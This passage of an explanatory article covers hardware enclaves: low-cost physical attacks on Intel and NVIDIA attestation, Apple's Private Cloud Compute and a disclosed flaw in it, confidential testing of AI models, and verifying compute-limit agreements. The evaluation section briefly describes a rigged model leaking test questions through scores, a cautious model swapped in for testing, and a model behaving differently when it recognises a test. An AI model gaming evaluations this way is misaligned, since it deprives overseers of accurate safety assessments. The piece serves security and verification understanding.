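The exception is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers or other tenants. A hacker in another country cannot open the machine, and a technician who opens it might be noticed. But many customers use enclaves because they do not want to trust the computer's owner, who has all the physical access an attacker needs. Google's description of its service lists the security of its own data centres among the protections against misuse by insiders, which is of little use to someone who distrusts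 Google.

Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap in cryptocurrency networks, some of which let anyone join with their own machine if it presents a valid attestation. One network, Secret, gave every participating enclave the same master key, so anyone who extracted one machine's private key could expose confidential data across the network. The TEE.fail team spent roughly $1,000 on second-hand parts, although defenders of such systems had argued that physical attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment. Earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000.

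The weakness arose because Intel gave up some protection so that server enclaves could use up to a terabyte of memory. An older version of its technology, made for personal computers, did not use deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. An AI model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than 270 times as much. Chipmakers have to design new hardware to make enclaves both secure and large enough for AI.

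Attackers can also compromise enclaves without physical access. The blog Unmitigated Risk's timeline of enclave failures includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. In February 2025, Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their own internal code, so an attacker could load a malicious update. Manufacturers can often correct such faults with an update, whereas the interposer attacks exploit a property of the hardware itself.

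### Checking where the computer is

Since the attacks, some operators of enclave networks have started to verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only specific processors they know are in one. These measures don't repair the encryption, and they require trust in the people who guard the building, though only to keep attackers away from the machines.

Apple's record of Google's hardware works in a similar way. An attacker who extracted a key from some other Intel server should not be able to pass that server off as part of PCC, because the server would not be in the record. Requiring two manufacturers helps for the same reason as checking a proof with two kernels, and has the same weakness, since one adversary may be able to defeat both. TEE.fail got past both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation in a single demonstration, though not against Apple's system.

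Moving servers into another company's building also raises a legal question. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what would happen if a government made a demand that bound Google but not Apple. If the enclaves work, Google has no readable data to hand over. But if a government could order Google to let government technicians into the building, they would have physical access to the servers, which chipmakers exclude from their guarantees.

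Apple's original design, unlike the chipmakers', assumed that a sophisticated attacker might reach a server and extract data from it, so phones spread their requests across many machines. This limits the harm from a few compromised servers, but it doesn't protect against an operator that can tamper with every server.

### A genuine program with a flaw

An attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in PCC that a security researcher named Drinor exploited. When a PCC server starts, it downloads and unpacks parts of its software. The unpacking program did not check where the files would go, so a specially made package could place files almost anywhere on the server. In Apple's research environment, Drinor used this flaw to redirect a server's internal reports, including some about its AI requests, to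 a machine under Drinor's control.

The flaw was in Apple's genuine software, so a phone that compared the hash with the public log would have found a match and had no reason to withhold the user's data. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the vulnerability, an attacker needed a privileged position on the network, and Apple had released a fix by May. Apple paid Drinor $150,000, its maximum reward for an attack on user data from such a position. Sentry does not report that anyone used the flaw against real users.

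Publication helped expose the flaw. Drinor found it with Apple's own research tools, and the released source code showed that a function meant to validate the packages was empty. On an ordinary cloud service, an outsider would have had neither the code nor a copy of the server to test. But publishing software is only useful if somebody reads it carefully, and PCC has grown. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents, lists chapters in Apple's security guide on image generation, speech, home security video and AI agents that use tools. Each feature adds code that could contain a similar mistake.

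A computer-checked proof could show that a critical component meets its specification, and the hash could then show that a server is running exactly that component. In May 2026, Apple published a plan for proving its cryptographic library correct with this kind of proof. A hash can also identify an AI model's billions of numbers exactly, but no one can tell from reading them how the model will behave, so someone still has to test it.

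### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Researchers have proposed using enclaves for such tests when the two sides do not trust each other. An AI company may refuse to hand over its model because it was expensive to train and a thief could copy it. A government testing body may want to keep its questions about making dangerous pathogens from leaking. If it sends them to the company's servers, the company can record them and train its next model to answer them well, which would ruin the test.

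With an enclave, the two sides first read and agree on a short program that runs the test. The enclave attests that it has loaded this program. The company then sends its model and the testing body sends its questions, both encrypted, and the program releases only the score. Neither side sees the other's secret, and both know how the score was calculated.

The program has to limit what it outputs. If it released the model's full answers, the company could learn what the questions were about, or submit a rigged model that repeated the questions. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits of information. A rigged model could still leak a little information through each score, and 1,000 runs could reveal up to about 830 bytes, enough for several questions, so the two sides would also have to limit the number of runs. FIDES, Microsoft's defence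 against prompt injection, similarly limits how much information an untrusted model can pass on by restricting its answer to yes or no.

The enclave can also include the model's hash in its signed result. If the company later offers the model to the public from an enclave, users can check that it is the model that was tested. Without this check, a company could submit a cautious model for testing and release a different one. The hash does not show that the test questions were good, or that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

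The risk depends heavily on where the computer is. An employee with a $1,000 interposer might be able to read the questions if the computer is in the company's own building, and the model would be at risk if it is in a government laboratory. A neutral site with guards from both sides would reduce the danger, but might not satisfy a company whose model is worth billions. The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted a model's parameters by observing patterns in encrypted memory.

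### Checking agreements on AI computing

Enclaves could also help governments or companies verify compliance with limits on AI chip use. Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each wants proof that the other is complying, but neither wants to reveal its programs or data. Their chips could sign records of which program ran, for how long and on how many chips, and an inspector would read only those records.

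If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to reach the limit, and 100,000 chips need about 29 days. A country might try to hide a large training run by splitting it into several smaller ones. To prevent this, each record could include the hash of the model at the start and end of the run. If one run starts from the model that another run ended with, the inspector adds their operations together.

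The records cover only the chips that produce them. A hidden data centre of other chips would not appear, so the inspector also needs an independent count of chips, perhaps from manufacturers' sales records. This arrangement is also unusually exposed to physical attack, because a government owns its chips, can work on them in private, and has far more than $1,000 to spend. If it extracted one signing key, it might be able to produce false records for any number of machines.

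Inspectors could seal the machines and visit without warning, much as Apple seals its servers and checks them again on arrival. They would also have to decide which programs the agreement allows. The same training program, with the same hash, can produce a model that reads medical scans or one that finds targets for missiles, depending on the data.
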